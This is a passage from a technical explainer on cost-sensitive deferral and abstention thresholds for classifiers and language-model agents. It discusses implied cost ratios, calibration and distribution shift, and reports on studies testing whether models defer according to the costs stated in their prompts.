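The best setting can also lie between two corners of the ROC convex hull, whereas with known costs some corner is always optimal. Pietraszek's counterexample amounts to a classifier that labels all 50 positive cases and 25 of the 50 negative cases as positive, and labels the other 25 negatives correctly. It can't rank the cases any more finely. If people can review only 15 cases, no corner of the hull makes use of those reviews, because the classifier would have to defer all 75 cases it labels positive or all 25 it labels negative. Deferring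 a random 15 of the 75 removes five errors on average and lowers the error rate from 25 in 100 to 20 in 85, or 23.5%. The paper's formula overstates this improvement. Pietraszek's program interpolated between neighbouring thresholds instead of choosing at random, which gave more stable results.

The shared rule also suggests trying different deferral costs until the number of deferrals fits the limit. At the diabetes clinic, the number of referrals drops from 46 to 36 when the fee rises above 4. If the specialist can see only 40 patients, the network should refer those 36 and four of the ten contested patients. A limit of 40 patients thus has the same effect as a fee of exactly 4.

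Pietraszek tested each model in 180 runs on the same 15 data sets. With a limit on deferrals, the cost per case acted on was significantly lower than for the best single threshold in 179 runs. That is an easy test because it leaves out the cost of deferrals. How closely the classifiers kept to their limits is more informative, and they met deferral limits much more accurately than error targets. The share of deferrals differed from its target by about 8% of the target on average, with a standard deviation of 19%. Under the other model, the reduction in error cost exceeded the required reduction by 31% on average, with a standard deviation of 118%.

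### The price implied by a limit

Anyone can convert a limit back into a range of costs. The next table does so for the 10,000 tasks, assuming that the agent either takes a whole group or defers it:

| Agent acts on | Deferral budget | Cap on selective risk | Cheapest when R is |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100% | below 0.05% | above 2,000 |
| A | 40% to 100% | 0.05% to 0.16% | 200 to 2,000 |
| A, B | 20% to 40% | 0.16% to 0.61% | 33.3 to 200 |
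| A, B, C | 5% to 20% | 0.61% to 1.58% | 5 to 33.3 |
| everything | below 5% | 1.58% or more | below 5 |

A 20% deferral budget and a 0.2% cap on selective risk both select groups A and B. That selection has the lowest cost only if R is between 33.3 and 200, so anyone who sets either limit is making an assumption about costs, perhaps without realizing it.

The range lets them check that position. If a deferral costs €5, they are assuming that a wrong action costs between €167 and €1,000. A manager who can't name the cost of a wrong action may still recognise that this range is too low. If a wrong action actually costs €5,000, R is 1,000, and keeping the 20% budget costs the company €40,000 more than deferring group B as well, a difference equal to the cost of 8,000 deferrals.

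Setting two thresholds for a two-class classifier implies a cost for each type of error, relative to the cost of a deferral. Suppose a clinic uses the diabetes network with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.90 because a neighbouring clinic does. Of the ten patients who score just below 0.90, four are healthy, so referring them makes sense only if four false alarms cost more than ten referrals. Of the eight who score above 0.90, one is healthy, so raising the alarm makes sense only if one false alarm costs less than eight referrals. The clinic is therefore acting as if a false alarm cost between 2.5 and 8 referrals. By the same reasoning, the lower threshold implies that a missed illness costs between 6 and 22 referrals.

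### Separate limits for each class

The method in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) does not need the ratio of the two error costs either. The user sets separate limits on the shares of positives and negatives that the classifier may defer. The program starts with its thresholds at opposite ends of the ROC curve, where the classifier would defer everything, and moves them towards each other in small steps until both limits hold. The method is meant to maximize the area under the ROC curve for the cases the classifier does not defer.

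They compared this method with Pietraszek's single limit on deferrals, using four public data sets and a classifier that labels each case by its three nearest neighbours. The single-limit method treated both errors as equally costly. The table gives the results for limits of 30%, with sensitivity meaning the share of labelled positives that the classifier got right:

| Data set | Positives / negatives | Positives deferred, one limit | Positives deferred, two limits | Sensitivity, one limit | Sensitivity, two limits |
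|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 300 / 700 | 39% | 30% | 45% | 76% |
| hepatitis | 32 / 123 | 12% | 9% | 60% | 85% |
| cmc | 333 / 1,140 | 42% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| abalone | 335 / 3,842 | 73% | 28% | 26% | 83% |

The separate limits stopped the deferrals from falling mainly on the rare class. But much of the gain in sensitivity arose because the single-limit method assumed equal error costs, a poor assumption when the rare class matters more. When Guan and colleagues made a miss twice as costly as a false alarm, that method's sensitivity on the abalone data rose from 26% to 73%, so even a rough guess about costs recovered most of the difference.

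The new method also deferred less than its limits allowed. On the cmc data, with limits of 10% for positives and 30% for negatives, it deferred only 0.5% and 0.9%.

In a separate test, Guan and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of costs for each of three cost models and compared their method with one that minimises total cost. Their method had the lower cost more often than the higher on all four data sets used. However, they took its limits from the other method's deferral rates, which had been calculated from the costs, so the test doesn't show how well people would do if they chose the limits without cost information.

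In a follow-up, Guan (2019) minimises each class's error rate as a separate goal, again with a deferral limit for each class. Lowering one error rate usually raises the other, so someone still has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

### Costs derived from the data

Zhang and Hu (2013), in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem*, ask the user for neither costs nor limits. They choose the thresholds that maximise the normalised mutual information between the true class T and the classifier's decision Y,

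[H(T) − H(T | Y)] / H(T).

Here H(T) is the entropy of the true class, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(T | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the decision is known. When deferral is allowed, the method uses a modified version of the mutual information that sums only over the cases the classifier labels. The method never labels every case negative, because the mutual information would then be zero.

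On a data set with 42 negatives for every positive, an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier missed 49% of the positives. With thresholds chosen by mutual information, it missed 19% of the positives and deferred 16% of them. It deferred 3.4% of all cases, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%.

Zhang and Hu then work out which costs would have led to the same thresholds, and call these the "equivalent" costs. They describe these costs as "objective" because the data alone determine them, and suggest using them as a reference when people set costs by judgement.

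The diabetes network shows that the costs implied by mutual information depend on how common the disease is. Without deferral, mutual information selects a threshold of 0.20 for the clinic's 76 patients. That threshold minimizes cost if a missed illness costs between 1.75 and 5 times as much as a false alarm. If only 1% of patients had diabetes and the network's error rates within each class stayed the same, mutual information would still select 0.20. But that threshold would minimize cost only if a missed illness cost between 90 and 257 times as much as a false alarm, even though the harm to a patient whose illness is missed would be the same.

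These costs follow from how rare the class is and how well the classifier separates it, not from anyone's actual losses. Replacing the classifier can therefore change them, which was Hand's objection to the area under the ROC curve. When a rare condition is serious, as it often is, the method errs in a useful direction, but it would give a rare, trivial fault the same weight as a rare cancer.

### Comparisons that hold at any cost

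Some comparisons between systems do not depend on R. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, assume only that all errors cost the same and that a deferral costs no more than an error. One system then beats another at any such cost in three situations:

- Both defer equally many cases, and it labels more of the rest correctly.
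- Both make equally many errors, and it defers fewer cases.
- Both label equally many cases correctly, and it defers more, which means that it makes fewer errors.

When none of these applies, the break-even value of R is the number of extra deferrals divided by the number of errors they avoid. Condessa and colleagues use the example of a classifier that defers 20 of 100 cases and labels 50 correctly and 30 wrongly. A rival that defers 30 and still labels 50 correctly avoids ten errors with ten extra deferrals, so it is at least as good at any admissible cost. If the rival still makes 30 errors, its extra deferrals have avoided no errors. If it makes 24, it has avoided six errors with ten extra deferrals, so it is better only if R is above 1.67.

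Knowing a range for R settles more comparisons. If R is at least 10, ten extra deferrals are worthwhile when they avoid more than one error. The rival with 24 errors is then clearly better, which we could not conclude knowing only that R was above 1.

Condessa and colleagues also propose a measure called classification quality, which is the share of cases that the system either labels correctly or defers when its label would have been wrong. The definition includes no costs, but their formula shows that it ranks systems exactly as expected cost does when an error costs twice as much as a deferral (R = 2). For an agent whose mistakes cost a hundred times as much as a deferral, it would give the best scores to systems that defer far too little.

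### When the cases get harder

Limits have a strong practical argument behind them. A company knows how many reviewers it employs, while it may never learn how much harm a wrong action does. A fixed limit, however, doesn't respond properly when the cases change. The next table compares three days with different mixes of tasks, when R is in fact 100. Costs are in units of one deferral, and the agent may split groups:

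| Day | Tasks in A / B / C / D | Cost-based rule | 20% deferral budget | 0.2% cap on selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 7,500 / 2,500 / 0 / 0 | 1,625 | 2,625 | 1,625 |
| ordinary | 6,000 / 2,000 / 1,500 / 500 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,514 |
| hard | 3,000 / 2,000 / 4,000 / 1,000 | 6,150 | 12,150 | 6,400 |

On the ordinary day, the deferral budget gives the same result as the cost-based rule. On the easy day, it sends people 2,000 tasks that the agent should have done. On the hard day, it makes the agent act on 3,000 tasks from group C, which raises the expected number of errors from 13 to about 102.

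The error cap adapts better here, but it lets the agent act on more risky tasks when more safe ones arrive. If 10,000 more group A tasks arrive on the ordinary day, the agent can act on about 643 group C tasks instead of 107, although nothing about group C has changed. A vendor could exploit this by padding the workload with trivial tasks.

The cost-based rule does best in the table partly because R is known and every deferral costs the same. On the hard day, it sends people 5,000 tasks. If they can review only 2,000, the other 3,000 wait in a queue or get a careless review, and the deferral cost used in the rule is no longer accurate. A deferral budget is the better choice when capacity is fixed for the day. When the company can add reviewers or let tasks wait with little harm, a threshold based on even a rough estimate of R is safer than deferring a fixed share of tasks.

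A company that uses a budget should recalculate the implied price whenever the mix of tasks changes. On the hard day, each additional review would prevent 0.03 errors, so a reviewer who handles 100 tasks a day would prevent three. The company may not know R, but it can ask whether preventing three errors is worth a day's wages.

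## What if the confidence scores or error rates are wrong?

The methods described so far treat the agent's error rates as known and only the costs as uncertain. But a company has to estimate the error rates from a test. The test may contain too few errors for a reliable estimate, the agent's confidence scores may not match how often it is right, and the tasks may change after the test.

### Rare errors

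If R is 1,000, the agent should act only on tasks with an error rate below 0.1%, and it takes a large test to show that a rate is that low. The probability that an agent with error rate e makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.1%, this probability falls to 5% at n = 2,995. A company therefore needs about 3,000 error-free trials to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. The company needs about 4,700 trials in total if the agent makes one error, and about 7,800 if the agent makes three.

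These figures come from the exact binomial distribution. General-purpose bounds need far more data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error in a classifier's accuracy. The simplest form of that inequality would require about 1.5 million error-free trials to support the same 0.1% limit, because it doesn't account for how little the number of errors varies when errors are rare.

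Suppose the company learned the error rates in the 10,000-task example from a test of that size, and the number of errors in each group happened to match the true rate:

| Group | Errors in the test | 95% range for the error rate | Range for the break-even R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 in 6,000 | 0.01% to 0.15% | 680 to 9,700 |
| B | 10 in 2,000 | 0.24% to 0.92% | 110 to 420 |
| C | 45 in 1,500 | 2.2% to 4.0% | 25 to 45 |
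| D | 100 in 500 | 16.6% to 23.8% | 4.2 to 6.0 |

Although group A has the most test cases, its break-even point is the least certain, because precision depends mainly on the number of errors. Even a manager who knew that R was exactly 1,000 could not be 95% confident that the agent should act on group A.

Whether uncertainty about the error rate matters depends on how the manager decides. A manager who averages over the uncertainty needs only the mean error rate, because the expected cost of acting is linear in the error rate. With a uniform prior, three errors in 6,000 trials give a mean of 4/6,002, or 0.067%, so the agent should act on group A for any R up to 1,500.

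A manager who wants a worst-case rule can include the error rate in the worst case. Let the error rate lie between e₁ and e₂, and R between L and H. With regret counted in deferrals, the earlier minimax regret rule for a single task now pairs the highest error rate with the highest R and the lowest with the lowest, so the agent should act when

e₁L + e₂H < 2.

For group A, with R between 10 and 1,000, the left side is about 1.46, so the agent still acts under minimax regret. Under minimax cost, it now defers group A's 6,000 tasks, because acting on them could cost as much as 8,800 deferrals.

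### Confidence bands

A confidence band shows the same uncertainty on a graph. In the 10,000-task example, the cost of acting on group A alone was 4,000 + 3R. The error range from the test widens that line into a band from 4,000 + 0.6R to 4,000 + 8.8R. At R = 10, the band is only about 80 deferrals wide. At R = 1,000, it runs from 4,600 to 12,800, so the plot can't show whether acting on group A is better than deferring everything, which costs 10,000.

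For two-class classifiers, Drummond and Holte compute the band by resampling. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 16 of 20 positive cases and 6 of 10 negative cases. A program repeatedly draws 20 new positives, each with an 80% chance of a correct label, and 10 new negatives, each with a 60% chance, and plots the cost line for each draw. The band covers the middle 90% of the lines at each point on the horizontal axis. It is narrowest near the class frequencies of the test set and widest at the edges, where the cost depends on only one class.

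One classifier may be better than another even if their bands overlap. Classifiers tested on the same cases often make the same mistakes, so the difference between their costs can be more certain than either cost. Drummond and Holte therefore resample the pairs of labels that the two classifiers gave to each case, and draw a band around the difference. Resampling fails when a test contains no errors, because every new draw also contains none and the band has zero width. The exact binomial limits are safer in that case.

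A band made by joining 95% intervals at individual points on an ROC curve can also be too narrow to contain the whole curve 95% of the time. Macskassy, Provost and Littman (2003), in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*, tested three ways of placing the intervals by checking how many curves from 1,000 new test sets stayed entirely inside the band. None reached 95%, because a curve has many points at which it can leave the band. A manager who looks at the whole curve before choosing a threshold therefore needs a band built from wider intervals.

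### Why a fitted hull looks too good

The ROC convex hull and the lower envelope of a cost curve are too optimistic because they keep the settings that did best in the test, and some of those did well by luck. Even random scores usually produce a hull above the diagonal in a small sample.

Rare errors make this bias worse. Suppose a company tests ten versions of an agent on 3,000 separate tasks each, and every version has a true error rate of exactly 0.1%. Each version has a 5% chance of making no errors, so the chance that at least one makes none is about 40%. If the company picks that version and cites its 3,000 error-free trials to claim 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%, the claim is wrong. The company should either test the chosen version on 3,000 fresh tasks or initially test every version on about 5,300 tasks and accept only one that makes no errors.

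A threshold calculated directly from the costs avoids this bias because it doesn't depend on the test results, but it works only if the scores are calibrated.

### A threshold for miscalibrated scores

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, ask which threshold to use when the calibration error is known only to be at most α. They consider a doctor who treats patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. If the predictions were perfectly calibrated, the best threshold would be c, the true risk above which treatment is worthwhile. They choose the threshold t that minimizes the worst-case regret over all patient populations and all predictors whose calibration error is at most α.

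If every score may be off by up to α, a patient with a score of t could have a true risk as high as t + α. Leaving that patient untreated gives a regret proportional to t + α − c. A patient just above the threshold could have a true risk as low as t − α, or 0 if t is below α. Treating that patient gives a regret proportional to c minus that risk. Setting the two regrets equal gives the threshold:

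- **c below α:** t = 2c − α, or 0 if that is negative
- **c between α and 1 − α:** t = c
- **c above 1 − α:** t = 2c − (1 − α), or 1 if that is greater than 1

Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk scores are above a threshold, and the scores can be off by up to α. In the middle range, a score that is too high can do as much harm as one that is too low, so the threshold stays where it was. Near 0, a score can be too low by the full α but can't be too high by as much, because risk can't be negative. The threshold therefore moves towards 0, and the doctor treats more patients. Near 1, it moves towards 1, and the doctor treats fewer. For example, if treatment is worthwhile above a 5% risk and scores can be off by 7 percentage points, the threshold falls to 3%, so the doctor should treat a patient with a predicted risk of 4%.

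Rothblum and Yona also solve the problem for a limit on the average calibration error, which allows large errors on a few patients. When c is below α, the threshold is then the larger of 1 + α − α/c and the lowest possible score.

For an agent, deferring corresponds to treatment, and c is 1/R. If the average calibration error may be 1%, the ordinary threshold is best up to R = 100, and from R = 101 the agent should defer everything.

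They tested both formulas on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. On a well-calibrated model, the formula for the average error did slightly better than the ordinary threshold, while the formula for the largest error often did worse. Few patients had high predicted risks, so the calibration error there was large, which made the second formula too cautious for everyone else. Allowing for calibration errors helped when training sets were small, but with more training data, a high α did more harm than good.

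In another test, they trained a model without information on which patients had suffered from a lack of oxygen. For those patients, the ordinary threshold was sometimes worse than treating everybody or treating nobody. The adjusted threshold with α = 0.2 removed this harm. But at that α the formula means treating everybody when c is below about 17% and nobody when c is above about 83%, so at those thresholds it can't do worse than the better of the two.

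### Uncertain costs and uncertain scores together

The two kinds of uncertainty fit into one worst case. Let s be the agent's stated error probability and let the true one differ from it by at most α. By the same reasoning as for group A, minimax regret lets the agent act when

(s + α)H + (s − α)L < 2,

with s − α replaced by 0 if it is negative. If L and H are equal, this is Rothblum and Yona's rule for low thresholds. The table gives the highest stated error probability at which the agent may act:

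| Largest calibration error α | R is 1,000 | R is between 10 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 0.05 percentage points | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 0.10 percentage points | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.15 percentage points | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 0.20 percentage points or more | defer everything | defer everything |

Once α reaches 2/H, the agent defers every task, whatever its score. If R could be as high as 200, this rule makes scores useless even when they are accurate to within one percentage point, which would be good enough for many purposes.

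The combined rule is so strict partly because it guards against the worst predictor and the least favourable R at the same time. Rothblum and Yona's proof shows that the worst predictor under a limit on the largest error gives everybody the same score and is wrong about everybody in the same direction. A company that has counted few errors among thousands of completed tasks has evidence against that combination and can use the narrower error ranges from its test instead.

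Decision calibration, a weaker guarantee than full calibration, can also justify trusting the scores. For an agent, it means that the average stated error probability matches the actual error rate both among the tasks it would act on and among those it would defer. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) study rules that maximise the worst-case expected benefit when calibration guarantees are incomplete. They show that the best rule is to trust the forecast completely if it is decision calibrated, but to ignore it and always take the safest action if there is no guarantee.

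If both averages match, the cost of following the scores equals the cost calculated from them in every situation consistent with the guarantee. In one of those situations, all the scores are exactly right, and no other rule based on them can have a lower cost. Therefore, no other such rule can have a lower worst-case cost.

For a known R, a company can check this by adding up the agent's stated error probabilities for the tasks it acts on and comparing the total with the number of errors. The company also needs a sample of deferred tasks where it can find out whether the agent would have been right. If R is only known to lie between 10 and 1,000, average stated and actual error rates have to match at every threshold from 0.1% to 10%, which again requires calibrated scores across that range.

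Recalibrating the scores can put them on the right scale, but it usually leaves their order unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot compare classifiers with an ideal that accepts all correct answers before any wrong ones. Under this ideal, a classifier that is right on 80% of cases could act on that 80% without an error. They split the shortfall from the ideal into five parts: noise in the labels, limits of the model, poor ranking, sampling error, and a remainder that includes changed conditions. Recalibration had little effect on the ranking part. Recalibration can therefore stop an agent from acting when it should defer, but it can't help the agent tell safe tasks from risky ones.

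### When class frequencies change

ROC curves and cost curves can predict a classifier's cost at new class frequencies only if its error rates within each class stay the same. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argue that these rates often change. They say this happens when the classes contain subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when the features of a case cause its class.

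*A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett and Flach, 2005) describes Webb and Ting's example of a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and there are no other commitments. Suppose each condition holds half of the time, independently of the other, and a classifier uses only the weather, predicting golf on every pleasant day. The golfer plays on 25% of days, and the classifier wrongly predicts golf on a third of the other days.

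If the golfer now plays on 40% of days because the weather is better, with 80% of days pleasant, the false-positive rate rises to two thirds. If the golfer plays that often because of more free time, with 80% of days free, the rate falls to one sixth. The ROC curve predicts one third in both cases.

Fawcett and Flach accept the criticism for cases like this, where the features cause the class, but reply that in many other cases the class causes the features. An infection causes fever and coughing, and when it spreads, more people have these symptoms, but the symptoms of an infected person stay the same. A worn heating element in a factory produces more defective fluorescent tubes, but the defects look the same. Fawcett and Flach concede that subclasses can still cause problems in these cases. Mobile-phone fraud may increase because one kind of fraudster becomes more active, and a detector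 may be better or worse at catching that kind than others.

Both sides agree on when the assumption fails, and Fawcett and Flach say that nobody can tell which type of problem is more common. An agent's errors probably belong to the type Webb and Ting had in mind, because task difficulty helps cause them. On the ordinary day in the 10,000-task example, groups A and B contain 8.2% of the errors the agent would make if it acted on every task. On the hard day, which has more tasks in groups C and D, they contain 3.5%. An ROC curve that treats wrong and right actions as the two classes would not reflect this change. A threshold on error probability still works, as long as the error rate within each group is unchanged.

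### Abstention under label shift

Label shift occurs when only the class frequencies change and each class looks the same as before. It makes calibrated scores wrong in a predictable way. You can correct a score by converting it to odds and multiplying by the class's new base-rate odds divided by its old base-rate odds.

Suppose an outbreak raises the share of ill patients from 10% to 30%. A patient with a score of 30% then has a 62% probability of illness, and a patient with a score of 2% has a 7% probability. In the earlier screening example, the test clears patients whose probability of illness is below 4%. Clearing the second patient would have been right before the outbreak, but that patient should now see the specialist.

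The new frequencies are often unknown, but a program can estimate them without labels. It guesses the frequencies, corrects all the scores, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2018), in *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift*, combined this method with several reject rules. They calibrated classifiers on equal numbers of positives and negatives, then tested them on data with two negatives for every positive. The table gives the share of positives found when 1% of negatives are false alarms and the classifier may defer 30% of cases:

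| Which cases to defer | Film reviews, uncorrected | Film reviews, corrected | Cats and dogs, uncorrected | Cats and dogs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| those with the largest estimated benefit | 62% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| those with scores closest to 50% | 44% | 56% | 41% | 52% |
| those between thresholds fitted to validation data | 70% | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Without deferral, the classifiers found 36% and 33% of the positives. Correcting the scores helped the first two rules. It also helped the third when deferrals were limited to 15%, but otherwise harmed it, probably because its thresholds had been fitted to the old frequencies. A threshold derived from costs does not have this problem, because a 4% probability of illness should lead to the same decision in any season.

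The correction can do harm if the change is not label shift. In the golf example, the classifier gives a 50% chance of golf on a pleasant day. When the share of golf days rises from 25% to 40%, the correction raises this to 67%. But the true chance is still 50% if the weather has improved, and 80% if the golfer has more free time. A company should find out why the frequencies changed before it corrects any scores.

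### Unfamiliar tasks

Sometimes the inputs change but their relation to the right answers does not. Heng and Soh (2025) study this problem, called covariate shift, in *Know When to Abstain*. They start from a classical statistical result that the best rejection rule compares how likely a case is if the prediction is right with how likely it is if the prediction is wrong. Their rules based on the ratio of these likelihoods consistently did better than existing ones in their experiments.

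If the data can change arbitrarily, no method can guarantee a low error rate while acting on every case. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier impossibility results that any guarantee must either assume something about the change or let the system abstain on some cases. PQ learning lets a classifier abstain on individual cases that it can't label reliably after the change. A related approach can reject the whole batch of new cases.

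A confidence threshold alone may not catch such cases. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that even a threshold that works well can stop reflecting real uncertainty when evidence is missing from the video. An agent may therefore need a separate rule for deferring unfamiliar tasks, even when its stated confidence is high. This rule matters most when R is high. At R = 10, an unfamiliar task is still worth doing if its error rate is 5%, but at R = 1,000 the company would need thousands of similar tasks to show that acting is safe.

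Checking a sample of the agent's completed work can also reveal a change, but slowly. If group A's error rate rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, reviewers have to check about 600 actions for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they check one action in ten, by then the agent will have acted on about 6,000 tasks and made about 30 errors. At R = 1,000, those errors cost five times as much as deferring all 6,000 tasks.

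## Do language-model agents defer according to stated costs?

To apply a threshold to a language-model agent, a company can have a separate program block any action when the agent's confidence is below the threshold, or it can state the costs in the instructions and let the model decide when to defer. The second method needs no confidence scores, but it works only if the model defers more often when the stated cost of errors is higher.

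### Thresholds that nobody chose

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) began by measuring how models behave when the instructions don't mention costs. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth data set, of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served only as a check.

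Each prompt included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction, saw it again, and then either acted on it or deferred to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the deferral rates at different accuracies. The accuracy at which this line crosses 50% is the model's implicit threshold. Setting it equal to 1 − 1/R gives the cost ratio that the model's behaviour implies:

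| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means the model would usually defer even if it were certain to be right, which no cost ratio can justify. Neither the size of a model nor its family predicts the threshold. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would lower the implied R from 11 to 2, probably without noticing. The thresholds are rough because several models deferred more at some higher accuracies than at lower ones, which a straight line can't capture.

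DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint. For each model, they found the stated accuracy that had produced the same deferral rate and used it as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). On average, GPT-5-mini's estimate (80%) was close to its actual accuracy (78%), but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 too high on toxic comments. The method assumes that a model treats its own estimate like an accuracy stated in the prompt, which may not be true.

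### Adding the costs to the instructions

In the next test, the prompt stated that a wrong answer cost four times as much as deferring. At R = 4, the model should act only if the accuracy is above 75%. The table shows how often the models chose correctly between acting and deferring, with the accuracy hint in every prompt:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| no costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
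| costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B was the only model for which stating the costs had no effect by itself, although the paper's introduction draws this conclusion without limiting it to that model. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points, perhaps because users can't switch its reasoning off completely. Even at its best, GPT-5-mini got about one choice in eight wrong, although it only had to compare an accuracy given in the prompt with 75%.

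Fine-tuning removed nearly all of these errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio R and compared the result with 1. The trained model chose correctly almost 100% of the time at six cost ratios from 2 to 50, even on the film data, which it had not seen in training.

Without the hint, the model chose correctly only about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy it used, usually between 75% and 85%. Any accuracy in that range leads to acting at R = 2 or 4 and deferring at R = 8 or more, so the decision depended almost entirely on R rather than on the case. That was often good enough at extreme cost ratios, but at R = 4 the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. If R were between 10 and 1,000, a model with such estimates would defer all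 10,000 tasks in the running example.

The training therefore taught the model to apply the rule, but not to judge how likely it was to be wrong. A company that has measured accuracies to put in the prompt hardly needs the model to apply the rule, because a program can multiply two numbers more reliably.

### The wording matters more than the number

Tests with factual questions have found similar problems. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points (the highest penalty corresponds to R = 101). The models kept answering almost every question, even on a very hard exam where most of their answers were wrong. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made no difference.

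*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. It tests 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts contain only the scoring rule, while others add a line that limits the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% (R = 2) | 75% (R = 4) | 90% (R = 10) |
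|---|---|---|---|---|
| without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| with the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At R = 4, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%, while raising R from 2 to 10 slightly lowered abstention in both rows. A company that saw 91% abstention therefore couldn't conclude that the model was responding to the cost of errors, because abstention would be about as high at R = 2. Without the extra line, one model version switched inconsistently between answering and abstaining on 40% of the questions, for example by answering a question at a high threshold after declining it at a lower one.

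Larger models seem to respond somewhat better. The paper cites a case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% all four scored lower than if they had never answered. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also found a clear response. They told GPT-4o to rate its confidence silently and to pass a multiple-choice question to an all-knowing adviser if the rating was below a threshold T. Deferrals rose with T, but not as instructed. According to their fitted model, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to defer when

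T ≈ 1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%, so GPT-4o deferred half the time when it should always have answered. At 100% confidence it gives about 82%, so with a stated threshold of 90% the model would usually defer even if it were certain.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed that confidence causally affects abstention. When they shifted the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, from low towards high confidence, abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. But the instruction that had worked for GPT-4o produced few abstentions in Gemma, so they tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most at a threshold of 100%. There is therefore good evidence that models use confidence when deciding whether to abstain, but only weak evidence that they apply a stated threshold correctly.

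Payoffs can also improve behaviour without producing the right threshold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) announced one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of error is below 30%. They also asked for a confidence score and added principles such as humility. On questions about obscure facts, the error rate among GPT-5 mini's answers fell from 53.3% with a plain prompt to 35.5%, while the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 56%. Because the error rate was still above 30%, the model would have scored more by always saying "I don't know".

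All these tests give the model a single threshold or cost ratio, and apparently no published test gives it a range. Such a test could state that R is between 10 and 1,000 and check that the model acts when its error probability is below 0.1%, defers when it is above 10%, and treats the contested cases in between consistently. Published tests of abstention and deferral cover models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but apparently not yet the newest ones. Until they do, a company that knows its costs only as a range should work out the threshold itself instead of expecting the model to do so.

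### Applying the threshold outside the model

A separate program always applies the threshold as written, but its decisions still depend on the model's confidence. When Wang and colleagues used such a program to apply the threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on the hard exam at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten scores remained below the zero that a program would have earned by abstaining on every question, because the models' stated confidence was far too high.

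*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* therefore first recalibrates the scores on labelled questions. With an external threshold, the share of questions answered fell from 46% at R = 2 to 17% at R = 4 and 4% at R = 10. However, a recalibration fitted to one set of trivia questions failed on another set about more obscure subjects. At R = 4, the models answered 29% of those questions and scored lower than if they had never answered.

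*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applies an external threshold to a help desk that must send each request to one of eight departments. In its cost model, a correct automatic decision costs nothing, a decision by a person costs 1, and a wrong automatic decision costs 5. R is therefore 5, and a program should route a ticket automatically only if its choice is at least 80% likely to be right.

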